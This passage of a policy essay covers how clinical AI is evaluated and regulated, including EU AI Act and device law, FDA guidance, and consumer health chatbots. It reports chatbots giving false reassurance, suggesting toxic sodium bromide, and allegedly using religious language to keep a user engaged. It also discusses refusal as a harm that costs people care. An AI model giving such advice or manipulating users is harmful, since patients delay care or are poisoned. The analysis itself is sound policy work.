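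The slowness of trials is harder to fix. The Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026, when much better models were available. Repeating a trial of that size after every update would be impractical. Researchers could instead check something quicker to measure, such as the quality of clinicians' notes, but better notes may not mean better outcomes for patients. In the Kenyan trial, the odds that a clinician recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI, yet the trial could not show that fewer treatments failed.

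### Monitoring after release

Trials of new drugs are usually too small and too short to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting evidence after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance. In 2021, Embi proposed "algorithmovigilance", the same practice for algorithms in healthcare. This monitoring can show whether a system stays safe among patients more varied than those in its trial.

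Drug monitoring systems must be adapted to cover AI, because a model's accuracy may drift and each update may introduce new faults. Hospitals have to record which version produced each output. They should also decide in advance what result would make them act and what they would do, because by the time something goes wrong, staff will already depend on the tool. Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest responses such as restricting a tool's use or going back to an earlier version.

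Recalls are one publicly visible result of monitoring. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation. Some of the newer devices had therefore not been on sale long enough to show their problems.

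Among devices without a clinical performance study, 7.8% had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. This gap is weaker evidence for testing before sale than it appears, because it shrank when Ren and colleagues accounted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the plausible ranges overlapped almost completely.

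It is also unclear how many of the recalls were related to AI. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, so some of the faults may have been mechanical or electrical. Recall rates don't measure harm either, because a company may recall a device before it injures anyone, and a dangerous device that nobody suspects stays on sale.

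### Incident reporting

Hospitals and airlines both learn from accidents by collecting reports of them. The FDA keeps a database called MAUDE, which takes reports about medical devices from manufacturers, health workers and the public. Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia studied 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 about devices that used machine learning. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin's summary of the results, 16% of the reports described harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% described near misses.

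Problems with how people used devices seem to have mattered more than their share of reports suggests. HealthExec's *‘Maude’ analysis uncovers problematic AI patterns* (2023) reports that only 7% of the events were problems of use, but that these were four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the device. Since 7% is about 19 reports, the ratio is uncertain. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes people who checked a home heart monitor while having a heart attack. It showed a normal rhythm, and some of them delayed getting help. The monitor couldn't detect heart attacks and wasn't sold for that purpose, so a test of its stated function would have found nothing wrong.

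It would be a mistake to conclude that these devices harm 16% of patients, or any other percentage. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × events per use × share of events that someone reports.

MAUDE gives the number of reports about a device but not how many times the device was used, so it can't show which device has the higher event rate. Suppose device A has 40 reports from two million uses and device B has four from 20,000. If staff reported every event, A would have had two events per 100,000 uses and B 20, a rate ten times as high. The comparison could change again if staff reported a larger share of events for one device than for the other.

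*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in a larger set of 943 reports. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and an app-based blood glucose meter, accounted for about 63% of them. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that either product is unsafe, because nobody knows how often people used them and the manufacturers may have been diligent about reporting. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether a health professional had made the report. Two reports were classified as deaths, but neither description linked the death to the device.

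The figures from the Macquarie study also suggest that hospitals and manufacturers report few of their near misses. Near misses often outnumber injuries, but the reports in the study described about four cases of harm for every near miss. Staff who catch an AI's mistake in time probably correct it without reporting it, so other hospitals don't learn from it.

In August 2026 the American patient safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A shared network could reveal a fault that each hospital has seen only once. Its value will depend on what the reports contain. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want each report to give the product and version, the system's input and output, the user's response, and what happened next. They also want a count of uses where possible, which would allow an estimate of the error rate.

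Staff can report an AI error only if they know AI played a part. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in the organisation, and a flag for AI in the reporting system staff already use. Someone who understands the tool would then review each flagged report. With a simple button for marking strange outputs, staff could also report smaller concerns that they wouldn't fill in a form about. Even so, staff may not notice a mistake that a model makes every day, because they come to regard the output as normal.

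### Which methods carry over

The table sorts the methods by how well they work for clinical AI. For methods that began in medicine, it describes how well they carry over from drugs and ordinary devices.

| Method | Origin | What it can establish | Carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style benchmarks | AI research | Medical knowledge | Poorly | Exams leave out local conditions and the response of staff |
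| Benchmarks of realistic cases | AI research | How often advice is harmful or incomplete | With changes | Local clinicians have to help choose the cases, and the score has to count omissions |
| Adversarial testing | Computer security and AI safety | That a particular failure is possible | Unchanged | The procedure is the same, and only the test cases are medical |
| Interpretability during development | AI research | Which inputs influence a model | With changes | Clinicians have to judge whether the influence makes medical sense |
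| Explanations at the bedside | AI research | What may have influenced one prediction | Poorly | They have not reliably protected clinicians from wrong advice |
| Safety cases | Engineering | Whether the evidence covers the known hazards | With changes | Each hospital has to add evidence about its own patients and staff |
| Randomised trials | Medicine | Whether patients do better overall | With changes | Models change quickly, and trials have to record how staff respond |
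| Monitoring after release | Medicine | Whether a system stays safe in ordinary use | With changes | Hospitals have to track versions and allow for treatment that changes outcomes |
| Incident reporting | Medicine and aviation | What kinds of failure occur | With changes | Reports have to identify the AI and its version, and give a count of uses |

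## General AI law or medical device law

Trials, safety cases and monitoring cost money and can produce embarrassing results, so developers and hospitals may skip them unless a law requires them. Legislators can regulate clinical AI through a law that covers AI in every sector, through medical device law, or through both.

Each arrangement suits a different view of clinical risk. A general AI law is enough if AI fails in hospitals for the same reasons as in banks, with similar consequences. Device law is enough if the danger depends mainly on the disease and the treatment, which device regulators already understand. Anyone who thinks the causes are general but the setting is special has a reason to want both laws, but then needs a way to keep manufacturers from having to prove the same thing twice. The European Union has debated this for the past year and may change its position again.

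### How a medical device becomes high-risk AI

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. A medical device is high-risk if AI is the device itself or one of its safety components, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. This follows from the Act's Annex I, a list of EU product laws that includes those on medical devices in general and on laboratory tests of samples such as blood.

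The outside assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether a product meets the law. Most devices in the lowest risk class don't need one. But software goes into a higher class if doctors use its information to decide on a diagnosis or treatment, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Rethinks How to Regulate AI in Medical Devices* explains. Most clinical AI is used this way, so most AI devices are high-risk.

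The Act also classes some clinical systems as high-risk because their uses appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses of AI. These include triaging emergency patients and helping public authorities decide who is eligible for health services. Some of these systems are not medical devices, so device law alone would not cover them. An algorithm like the one that ranked patients by cost might be an example if a public health service used it.

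### A year of moving between two lists

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk products in Section A. Hardly any of them apply directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft, and the EU relies on each product's own law instead. Medical devices have been in Section A from the start.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act that would have delayed the duties on devices but kept devices in Section A of Annex I. A month later, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out a separate reform of device law that would move devices to Section B. The law firm Gleiss Lutz describes this as a fundamental realignment, after which the AI Act would apply to devices only to a very limited extent. The Commission expects the whole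 reform to save €3.3 billion a year, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025), which does not give a separate figure for the AI change.

The European Parliament then tried to use the Omnibus to make the move sooner. On 26 March 2026 it voted to abolish Section A and move every law in it to Section B, as IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* reports. The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council, wanted to keep both sets of rules for devices, and they prevailed. The agreement of 7 May, of which MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) gives the device industry's account, exempted industrial machinery after pressure from Germany but did not exempt medical devices. Parliament approved the agreement on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

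The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, leaves devices in Section A and postpones their high-risk duties by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Until it does, manufacturers have to plan for both laws in full.

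Devices on sale before August 2028 can stay on sale without meeting the new duties, unless their design changes significantly. This spares manufacturers from certifying old products again, but it may discourage them from improving those products. If retraining a sepsis model counted as a significant change, its maker would have a reason not to retrain it, even after its accuracy had fallen.

Parliament's health committee approved revisions to device law on 3 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, criticised exemptions from the AI Act the same day, which suggests that the move to Section B survived. The revisions are not yet law, because the full Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. The Council has already refused the move to Section B once.

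The exemption for machinery moved it to Section B on stricter terms than the Commission proposed for medical devices.

| | Devices, current law | Devices, Commission's proposal | Machinery, current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in Annex I | Section A | Section B | Section B |
| Do the AI Act's requirements apply directly? | Yes, from August 2028 | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| Must the Commission write matching rules into the product law? | No need | No, but it may | Yes |
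| Deadline for the matching rules | None needed | None | August 2028 |
| Does the AI Act put duties on organisations that use the product? | Yes | No | No |

### The arguments for moving devices

In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Olbrechts (2026) presents the position of MedTech Europe, the trade association for device manufacturers. He argues that the risk to a patient can't be separated from the device, so the people who assess the device should also assess its AI. He gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer, whose maker already has to prove that it works clinically and monitor it after sale. Olbrechts thinks a separate assessment of the AI would repeat this work without adding any meaningful check on safety.

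The view that medicine is a special case is partly right. Whether a false alarm matters depends on what happens next, and a notified body that knows cancer care can judge that better than a general AI inspector. But there is less duplication than the example suggests. Under the AI Act, the maker of a medical device follows the assessment procedure in device law and can include AI risks in its existing risk and quality systems. The burden comes from extra documents, slightly different definitions and the need for assessors to be approved under a second law.

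MedTech Europe's statements are also hard to reconcile. In April, Olbrechts praised Parliament for keeping the AI Act's safeguards and wanted them written into device law. In May, the association said that adding the Act's obligations on top of device law "does not raise the bar". If that were true, there would be little reason to copy the safeguards into device law.

Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, is more cautious in an interview with Medical Device Network. He welcomes a single set of rules in principle but expects a disorderly transition, because nobody knows when or whether all the requirements will reappear in device law. He particularly wants to keep the duty of human oversight. He also thinks responsible companies were already doing most of what the AI Act requires. That is a reason to expect modest costs from keeping the Act, but we can infer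 little from it about less careful companies.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo's (2026) objection is that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems in general, not that it overlaps with device law. She thinks the July changes were largely cosmetic and gave the EU more time. Moving devices to Section B would not answer her objection if the Commission then wrote the same demands into device law.

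### The arguments for keeping both laws

Two days before Parliament's March vote, three academics argued the opposite in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*. In their view, device law assesses safety and performance but was not designed for biased training data or unequal results between groups of patients. The July regulation's preamble similarly lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks and lack of transparency as risks inherent to AI, and describes the AI Act as a complement to product law. In effect, the EU has adopted the view that the risks of medical AI have causes common to AI in general, even though the medical setting is special.

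The academics also warned that patients need protection now, while rules copied into device law might arrive late or incomplete. This argument is weaker now that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties, since patients will wait until August 2028 either way. It still has some force because the Commission's proposal, unlike the Act, has no fixed date. Olbrechts accepts that delay is a real risk and asks the Commission to set clear dates. Legislators could follow the machinery exemption and require the Commission to write matching rules by a deadline.

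Their best argument is that device law mostly covers manufacturers, while the AI Act also has duties for "deployers", the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. Health Action International points out that many risks arise only when clinicians use a device. The evidence from Kenya supports this, because the clinicians' responses to the AI's advice were a bigger problem there than the advice itself, and better rules for manufacturers would have done little to improve those responses.

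A deadline like the one for machinery would not solve this problem. The matching rules for machinery have to reflect the AI Act's requirements for the system, its maker's quality management and incident reporting, but not the duties of deployers. The Commission's proposal for devices refers only to the requirements for the system. Olbrechts wants device law to reflect deployers' duties too, but suggests adding them to its list of safety requirements, which is an odd place for hospitals' duties because the list is about devices. National health law or hospital accreditation could fill the gap, though probably not in the same way in all 27 countries.

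The TÜV-Verband has campaigned against the move since the reform reached health ministers. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, from September 2026, it accuses legislators of using a cut in bureaucracy as a pretext for removing AI rules that the EU had only just confirmed. The association has an interest here because some of its members earn money as notified bodies, but its December warning about fewer independent checks still deserves attention. A device is high-risk under Annex I only if it needs an outside assessment, so a reform that let more manufacturers certify their own software would also take that software out of the high-risk category, even if devices stayed in Section A.

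Both sides worry about whether notified bodies can do the work. Olbrechts concedes that some are better at assessing AI than others. Under the European Union's July regulation, bodies approved under device law may assess high-risk AI on certain conditions for 18 months, until late January 2028. That is about six months before the duties on devices begin, and from then on the bodies will also need approval under the AI Act.

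### What each law leaves out

The two laws overlap on risk management, technical documents, quality systems and monitoring after sale. The table covers the main differences.

| Requirement | AI Act | Device law |
|---|---|---|
| Training data that suit the intended patients, with checks for bias | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Automatic records of how the system operates | Yes | Not explicitly |
| A design that helps people supervise the AI and resist automation bias | Yes | Only general rules on safe use |
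| Trained supervisors and monitoring at the hospital | Yes | Largely absent |
| Clinical evidence that the device works | No | Yes |
| A judgement that benefits to patients outweigh risks | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious injuries caused by a device | Leaves these to device law | Yes |

The AI Act deals mostly with what causes errors and how likely they are to be caught. Its accuracy and security rules mention data poisoning and adversarial inputs. Its data rules would have required the developer of a pneumonia model to consider whether X-rays from two hospitals were enough. The July regulation also lets developers and hospitals use sensitive personal data to look for bias, under strict conditions. This permission could matter a good deal, because Obermeyer and colleagues needed data on patients' race to find the bias in the cost algorithm.

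Device law deals more with what happens to the patient than the AI Act does. A model could meet every data requirement in the Act and still offer no clinical benefit. Under device law, assessors also weigh benefit against risk, so they can count the harm of leaving patients untreated. The AI Act has no equivalent step. If it were the only law, an assessor might prefer a system that rarely gives bad advice to one that finds more disease, even where the second would save more lives.

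Neither law covers everything that matters in a clinic. The AI Act addresses feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale, but that wording may not cover the hypothetical hospital model that stopped flagging the patients it helped, because that model did not learn between versions. The Act requires systems to be designed so that people can supervise them, and hospitals must assign trained staff to do so, but neither law explicitly requires anyone to measure how many of the AI's errors those staff catch. The July regulation weakened the general duty to train staff about AI by adding that nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

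On balance, the case for keeping both laws is stronger, mainly because the AI Act places duties on hospitals. That case would weaken if the EU put equivalent duties into another law with a firm date. The worst outcome would be to move devices to Section B and write the matching rules later, because the AI Act's protections would lapse before anything replaced them.

### The American approach

The United States has no general federal AI law, so the FDA handles much of the regulation of healthcare AI under medical device law. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so the same code sold for another purpose may not count as one.

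In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions from being regulated as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also give its recommendations to health professionals and let them review the reasons themselves instead of relying mainly on the software. A program that reads mammograms is therefore still a device, but one that suggests treatments based on a patient's notes and published guidelines may not be.

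The FDA narrowed its oversight further in January 2026, when it revised its decision support guidance. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In Europe, the same software would probably need assessment by a notified body, because doctors use its output to choose a treatment.

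The American exemption assumes that a health professional who can see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. But explanations did little to protect clinicians from wrong recommendations in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. That experiment used images, which the exemption excludes, but reading a language model's reasoning after a biased answer did not help physicians either.

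The FDA has gone further than most regulators in planning for updates. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow yearly recalibration of a sepsis model as long as each version still catches 60% of cases in a test on recent records. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a manufacturer defines in advance.

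Such plans are a sensible answer to distribution shift, because they let a manufacturer correct a model before its accuracy has been poor for long. They are less suited to models that change their own data. Each version of the model that stopped flagging patients matched its records well, so it would have passed every accuracy test. A plan for a model that guides treatment should therefore include some comparison with patients whose doctors worked without the model.

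### The British commission

The United Kingdom also lacks a general AI law and regulates clinical AI mainly as a medical device. In September 2025 its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. The commission asked for evidence on whether the current rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as systems change, and how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, health organisations and clinicians.

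The last of these questions divides the two sides in Brussels, but Britain can approach it differently because its one dominant health service can impose conditions on its own hospitals without a general AI law. If the commission recommends that hospitals test AI on their own patients and measure how well staff supervise it, the health service could make that a condition of buying the software. This would achieve most of what the European academics want from the AI Act's duties on deployers, at least for patients of public hospitals.

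### Whether AI developers can be governed like doctors

Some people want to use medicine's methods to govern AI in general. Many early statements of AI ethics adopted principles close to those of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that these principles work in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks.

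He describes four differences. First, doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first, while AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect. Second, medicine's long professional history has produced detailed standards of good conduct. Third, medicine has ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and professional guidance. Fourth, a doctor who fails a patient badly can lose a licence or face a lawsuit, whereas a software developer usually has no licence to lose.

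On this view, clinical AI needs binding, enforced duties, and a supplier's published principles are poor evidence of safety. For example, the cost algorithm's developer could have endorsed a fairness principle in good faith and still trained the system on spending, because nothing obliged the company to check whether equally ill patients got equal scores.

Mittelstadt's picture of medicine is arguably too flattering. The doctors who helped choose patients for the care programme had the professional duties he describes but corrected very little of the bias. Hospitals and insurers also have financial aims that conflict with patients' interests. These points weaken the contrast but don't remove it, because a patient can complain about a doctor to a professional body and has no similar recourse against an engineer.

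Another reply is that AI development could acquire the institutions it lacks. Medicine took centuries to build its own, but legislators can create duties much faster. Mittelstadt largely agrees, since he suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems. But individual licences may not help when hundreds of people contribute to a model and no single one of them decides how a patient is treated.

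An AI developer may be more like a drug company than a doctor. A drug company also has no professional duty to each patient, and its profits depend on sales. Regulators require evidence before a drug goes on sale rather than relying on the company's ethics, and some people want the same requirement for AI.

### Drug-style approval for frontier AI

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged the US Senate to require a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy AI widely. Supporters of this idea usually want to apply it to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They argue that companies know the most about their own products but have little reason to look for problems, and that requiring evidence before a product can be sold would make companies produce it.

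In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) conclude that a simple copy of the FDA's approval system would suit frontier AI badly. They define approval regulation as a system in which a government licenses a product at least partly on the results of required experiments. Carpenter is a political scientist known for his history of the FDA.

Regulators would struggle to define the product. An apixaban tablet is the same in every pharmacy, but a model changes when somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. The medical versions of one small Llama model were all less safe than the general-purpose version, by very different amounts, so a hospital could have learned little about any of them from the approval of the general-purpose version.

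The harms are also harder to specify. A drug trial can count deaths and strokes, but nobody has a full list of the harms a frontier model might cause or knows how likely each one is. Even a known harm can be too rare for a trial to measure. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one in a million uses, researchers would need to observe about three million uses without it occurring.

Drugs mostly injure the people who take them, so a trial with consenting volunteers can contain the danger. An AI system may harm people who never used it, for instance if someone steals the model or uses it to attack a hospital. Responsibility for a drug also rests mainly with one manufacturer, while different companies may train an AI model, adapt it, build a product on it and run it.

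Supporters can answer some of these points. A regulator could approve a model for particular uses and require a new application when a company changes it substantially. It could allow a limited release first and a wider one later, much as drug trials begin with a few volunteers. Testers can use adversarial testing to look for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur. Carpenter and Ezell themselves expect some of the problems to become easier with better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation.

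The approval process can also do harm by causing delay, as is well known in medicine. Patients can die while a regulator reviews a drug that would have saved them, and delaying a useful AI system would do the most harm to patients who have no doctor.

Most of the objections are weaker for an AI system with one medical purpose. A program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease has a fixed version, a defined group of patients and a result that a specialist can check. The FDA could estimate from a single trial how many cases the program would miss. To approve a frontier model, a regulator would first have to decide which kinds of failure to measure.

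## General-purpose chatbots, liability and the limits of device rules

The program that screens for diabetic eye disease is also easier to regulate because its maker states what it is for. Device law in both Europe and the United States depends heavily on this statement of intended purpose. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can avoid making such a statement, so the chatbot may give a patient the same advice as a regulated device without any regulator having reviewed it.

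### One question about chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has had chest tightness for 20 minutes and wants to know whether she needs emergency care. Three hypothetical products could help answer her question.

Software in a clinic may read the electrical signal from a patient's heart through electrodes and report a probable heart attack. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), classes such software as a device because it analyses the signal for a medical purpose.

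A doctor could instead type the patient's symptoms into a reference tool. If the tool lists possible causes and shows its reasons, it may qualify for the American exemption of decision-support software from device rules. It would lose the exemption if its maker meant it for emergencies, because the FDA thinks a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. Software that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours is therefore still a device.

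A patient at home might ask a chatbot. The guidance states that software which gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, but the definition still depends on intended use. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

| | Heart-signal software | Doctor's reference tool | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the answer | A nurse or doctor | A doctor | The patient |
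| Maker's stated purpose | Detecting heart attacks | Helping doctors compare possible causes | General help, excluding diagnosis and treatment |
| Do device rules apply? | Yes | No, unless it is for emergencies or fails another condition | Disputed, and not in current practice |
| Main other protection | Malpractice and product liability law | Malpractice law and the doctor's licence | Consumer protection and product liability law |

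All three might tell her to call an ambulance, but the person who gets an answer from the product with the least outside review is also the least able to judge whether that answer is right.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI ranks software by how strongly it directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information. Hall Render notes in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that adding "talk to your doctor" may not lower the ranking.

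However, the ranking applies only to devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not explain which generative AI functions are devices. The FDA's paper also does not change any policy.

### Chatbots that can read medical records

In July 2026 OpenAI began letting adult users in the United States connect their medical records and fitness data to ChatGPT. More than 300 million people a week ask it about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Records could supply important details that patients leave out when they ask a chatbot, but they can also mislead. OpenAI warns that a drug may remain listed after a patient has stopped taking it. In the invented example of the renewal agent, the same kind of gap led the agent to send a man more apixaban.

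The launch also makes it harder to separate a health product from a general one. OpenAI first tested a dedicated health space, but more than 70% of its testers' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, so a rule that applied only to that space would have missed most of them. The company now lets the chatbot use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission.

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, does not cover consumer health apps, as Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) explains. OpenAI promises not to use the records that users connect to train its models or target advertisements. A company that breaks such a promise may face penalties under consumer law, but a hospital has legal duties over the same records even if it promises nothing.

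Evidence on the chatbot's safety is mixed. An OpenAI executive quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* said that the latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid recommending it needlessly 99% of the time. Even a very small error rate can affect many people. If 300 million people each asked one question in a week, and one in 1,000 had an emergency, a chatbot that was 99% accurate on both measures would miss 3,000 emergencies and needlessly recommend emergency care to about three million people. The second number is surely too high, since many people ask about diet or a laboratory result.

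Fox News describes a less favourable study that tested ChatGPT Health on 60 scenarios in 960 interactions. It generally handled clear emergencies such as strokes well but underestimated many other urgent problems. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still recommended waiting. The study's results and the company's could both be right, because they came from different cases and perhaps different models.

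### The Florida lawsuit

On 22 July 2026, the day before the launch, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report, sets out his allegations. Winters had recurrent dizzy spells in 2025, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, advised him to limit his movement and stay at home. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it told him this was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs caused by blood clots. His doctors thought lack of movement had probably caused it.

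Winters also alleges that the chatbot used religious language to keep him engaged, and that it at first advised him to consult a professional but later stopped. If that is true, a test of its first few answers would have missed the problem.

The lawsuit makes eight legal claims, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer protection and privacy laws, according to Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from Winters's lawyers. It also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Winters wants damages, a pause in the health product until outsiders have audited it, and an order requiring ChatGPT to end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help.

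OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. It added that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem and could keep useful tools from those who need them.

The court will have to decide whether the allegations are true and whether better advice would have led Winters to seek care sooner. His request that the chatbot end the conversation could do harm by leaving a frightened person unable to ask which number to call. It would be safer for the chatbot to give clear emergency advice and keep answering.

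OpenAI's reply also has a weakness, because part of its defense of ChatGPT conflicts with the disclaimer. The company argues that many people can't get timely care. A chatbot can help those people only if they act on its answers, but OpenAI tells them in the disclaimer not to use it in place of a doctor.

### What the states have done

48 states have more than 200 AI statutes between them, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026). Most are narrow and deal with transparency, consumer protection or the safety of children. Their future is uncertain because a presidential order of December 2025 authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

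A few states have passed laws specifically on medical or therapy chatbots. In 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and limited what their suppliers may do with users' data. California banned AI products from using titles or wording that falsely suggest a healthcare licence.

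These laws can stop a company from calling its product a therapist, but they are less suited to a general chatbot that a depressed person uses for therapy. Many suppliers already avoid medical claims. The FDA observes that companies sell most digital mental health products as wellness apps, which the agency has not reviewed. A state law that depends on what a supplier offers or advertises leaves much the same gap as device law.

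### The case for access

Any remedy that makes chatbots less willing to answer could also harm people. Suppose 1,000 people have dangerous symptoms, and without a chatbot 700 would seek care and 300 would stay at home. A chatbot persuades 200 of the 300 to seek care but wrongly reassures 50 of the 700, who then stay at home. With the chatbot, 850 people seek care, 150 more than without it.

The 50 have a reason to sue, while the 200 may never know that they would otherwise have stayed at home. If the company responded to lawsuits by refusing medical questions, it would protect the 50, but the 200 would stay at home. Lawyers and regulators would see fewer complaints even though fewer people were getting care.

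The real numbers are unknown. In the British trial of older models, people with chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as people without them, so a large benefit is far from certain. The access argument is a good reason to compare chatbots with what people would otherwise do, but it doesn't justify exempting them from testing, because only testing can show whether they help.

### Four remedies and the objections to them

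The Petrie-Flom Center's article argues that American law already allows the FDA to treat chatbots as medical devices. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its advertising, its design and what the company knows about its customers. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbot about symptoms, and it invites them to connect their medical records.

An obvious objection is that publishers of medical books also know that readers diagnose themselves. The article responds that a chatbot tailors its output to one person's records, which makes the output look like a medical judgement. This difference is real and has grown since July. But this approach could also discourage safety work. OpenAI trains its models to recognise when someone needs urgent care, and a regulator could cite that training as evidence of a medical purpose. A company that wanted to avoid device law might then do less of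 this training.

Device law works better for a narrow product than for a general chatbot, because nobody can list all of a general chatbot's uses. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. Some lawyers also question the agency's authority over software that does a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies that would have to follow the rules, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools.

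**Testing for medical safety before release.** Ruani begins the case for enforceable safety standards in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* with a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt. It suggested sodium bromide, and he was later in hospital with bromide poisoning. When his doctors repeated the question, ChatGPT suggested bromide again and did not warn that it was toxic.

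The FDA's discussion paper describes a possible test modelled on how medicine assesses its own staff. Innolitics lists ten elements of the test, including recognising emergencies, asking for missing information and calculating doses. A product could fail by sending too many people to hospital or refusing to answer too often, as well as by giving false reassurance. Depending on the risk, its maker would then confirm the results with real patients' data, actors playing patients or a clinical study.

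The FDA has proposed this test only for devices. Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, and a model may change soon after it passes. Innolitics wants the agency to accept less evidence before sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. This would save its clients money, and monitoring finds faults that no early test could predict. But patients would bear the risk in the meantime, so this approach is easier to defend for questions about a rash than about chest pain.

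Disclosure rules could require companies to tell users that they are talking to software, that it makes mistakes, or how well it did in tests. Such rules would cost companies little and wouldn't keep anyone from getting advice. But a general warning does little to protect users, especially those who have no doctor to consult instead. Published test results and injury reports would be more useful, because researchers and hospitals could act on them even if few patients read them.

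Courts can act without a new statute, compensate the injured and force a company to hand over internal documents. In May 2026, the parents of a man who died of an accidental overdose sued OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT gave bad advice because its design was defective, according to Futurism's *Not a Doctor*. To judge that claim, a court would consider whether the company could have built a safer product. Winters's lawyers go further and want chatbots to meet the standard of a licensed physician, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. That standard is hard to apply to chatbots because they can't examine patients.

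Lawsuits also come only after an injury, and only from people who know that AI contributed to it. They are useful when prevention fails, but testing is more likely to prevent the injury. The most promising approach is probably to require tests of how chatbots respond to urgent symptoms, publish the results, and use lawsuits to address the failures that remain.

### Who is liable when a clinician uses AI

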